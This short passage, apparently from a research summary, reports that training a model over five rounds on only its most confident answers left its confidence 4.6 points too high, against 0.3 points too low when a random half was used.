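Sumit and colleagues also tried keeping only the half of the answers about which the model was most confident. After five rounds, the model's confidence was 4.6 points too high, compared with 0.3 points too low after the same amount of training on a random half of the answers. They tested this filter in only one run, but the result is unsurprising, since the filter selects the answers that least need reinforcing.
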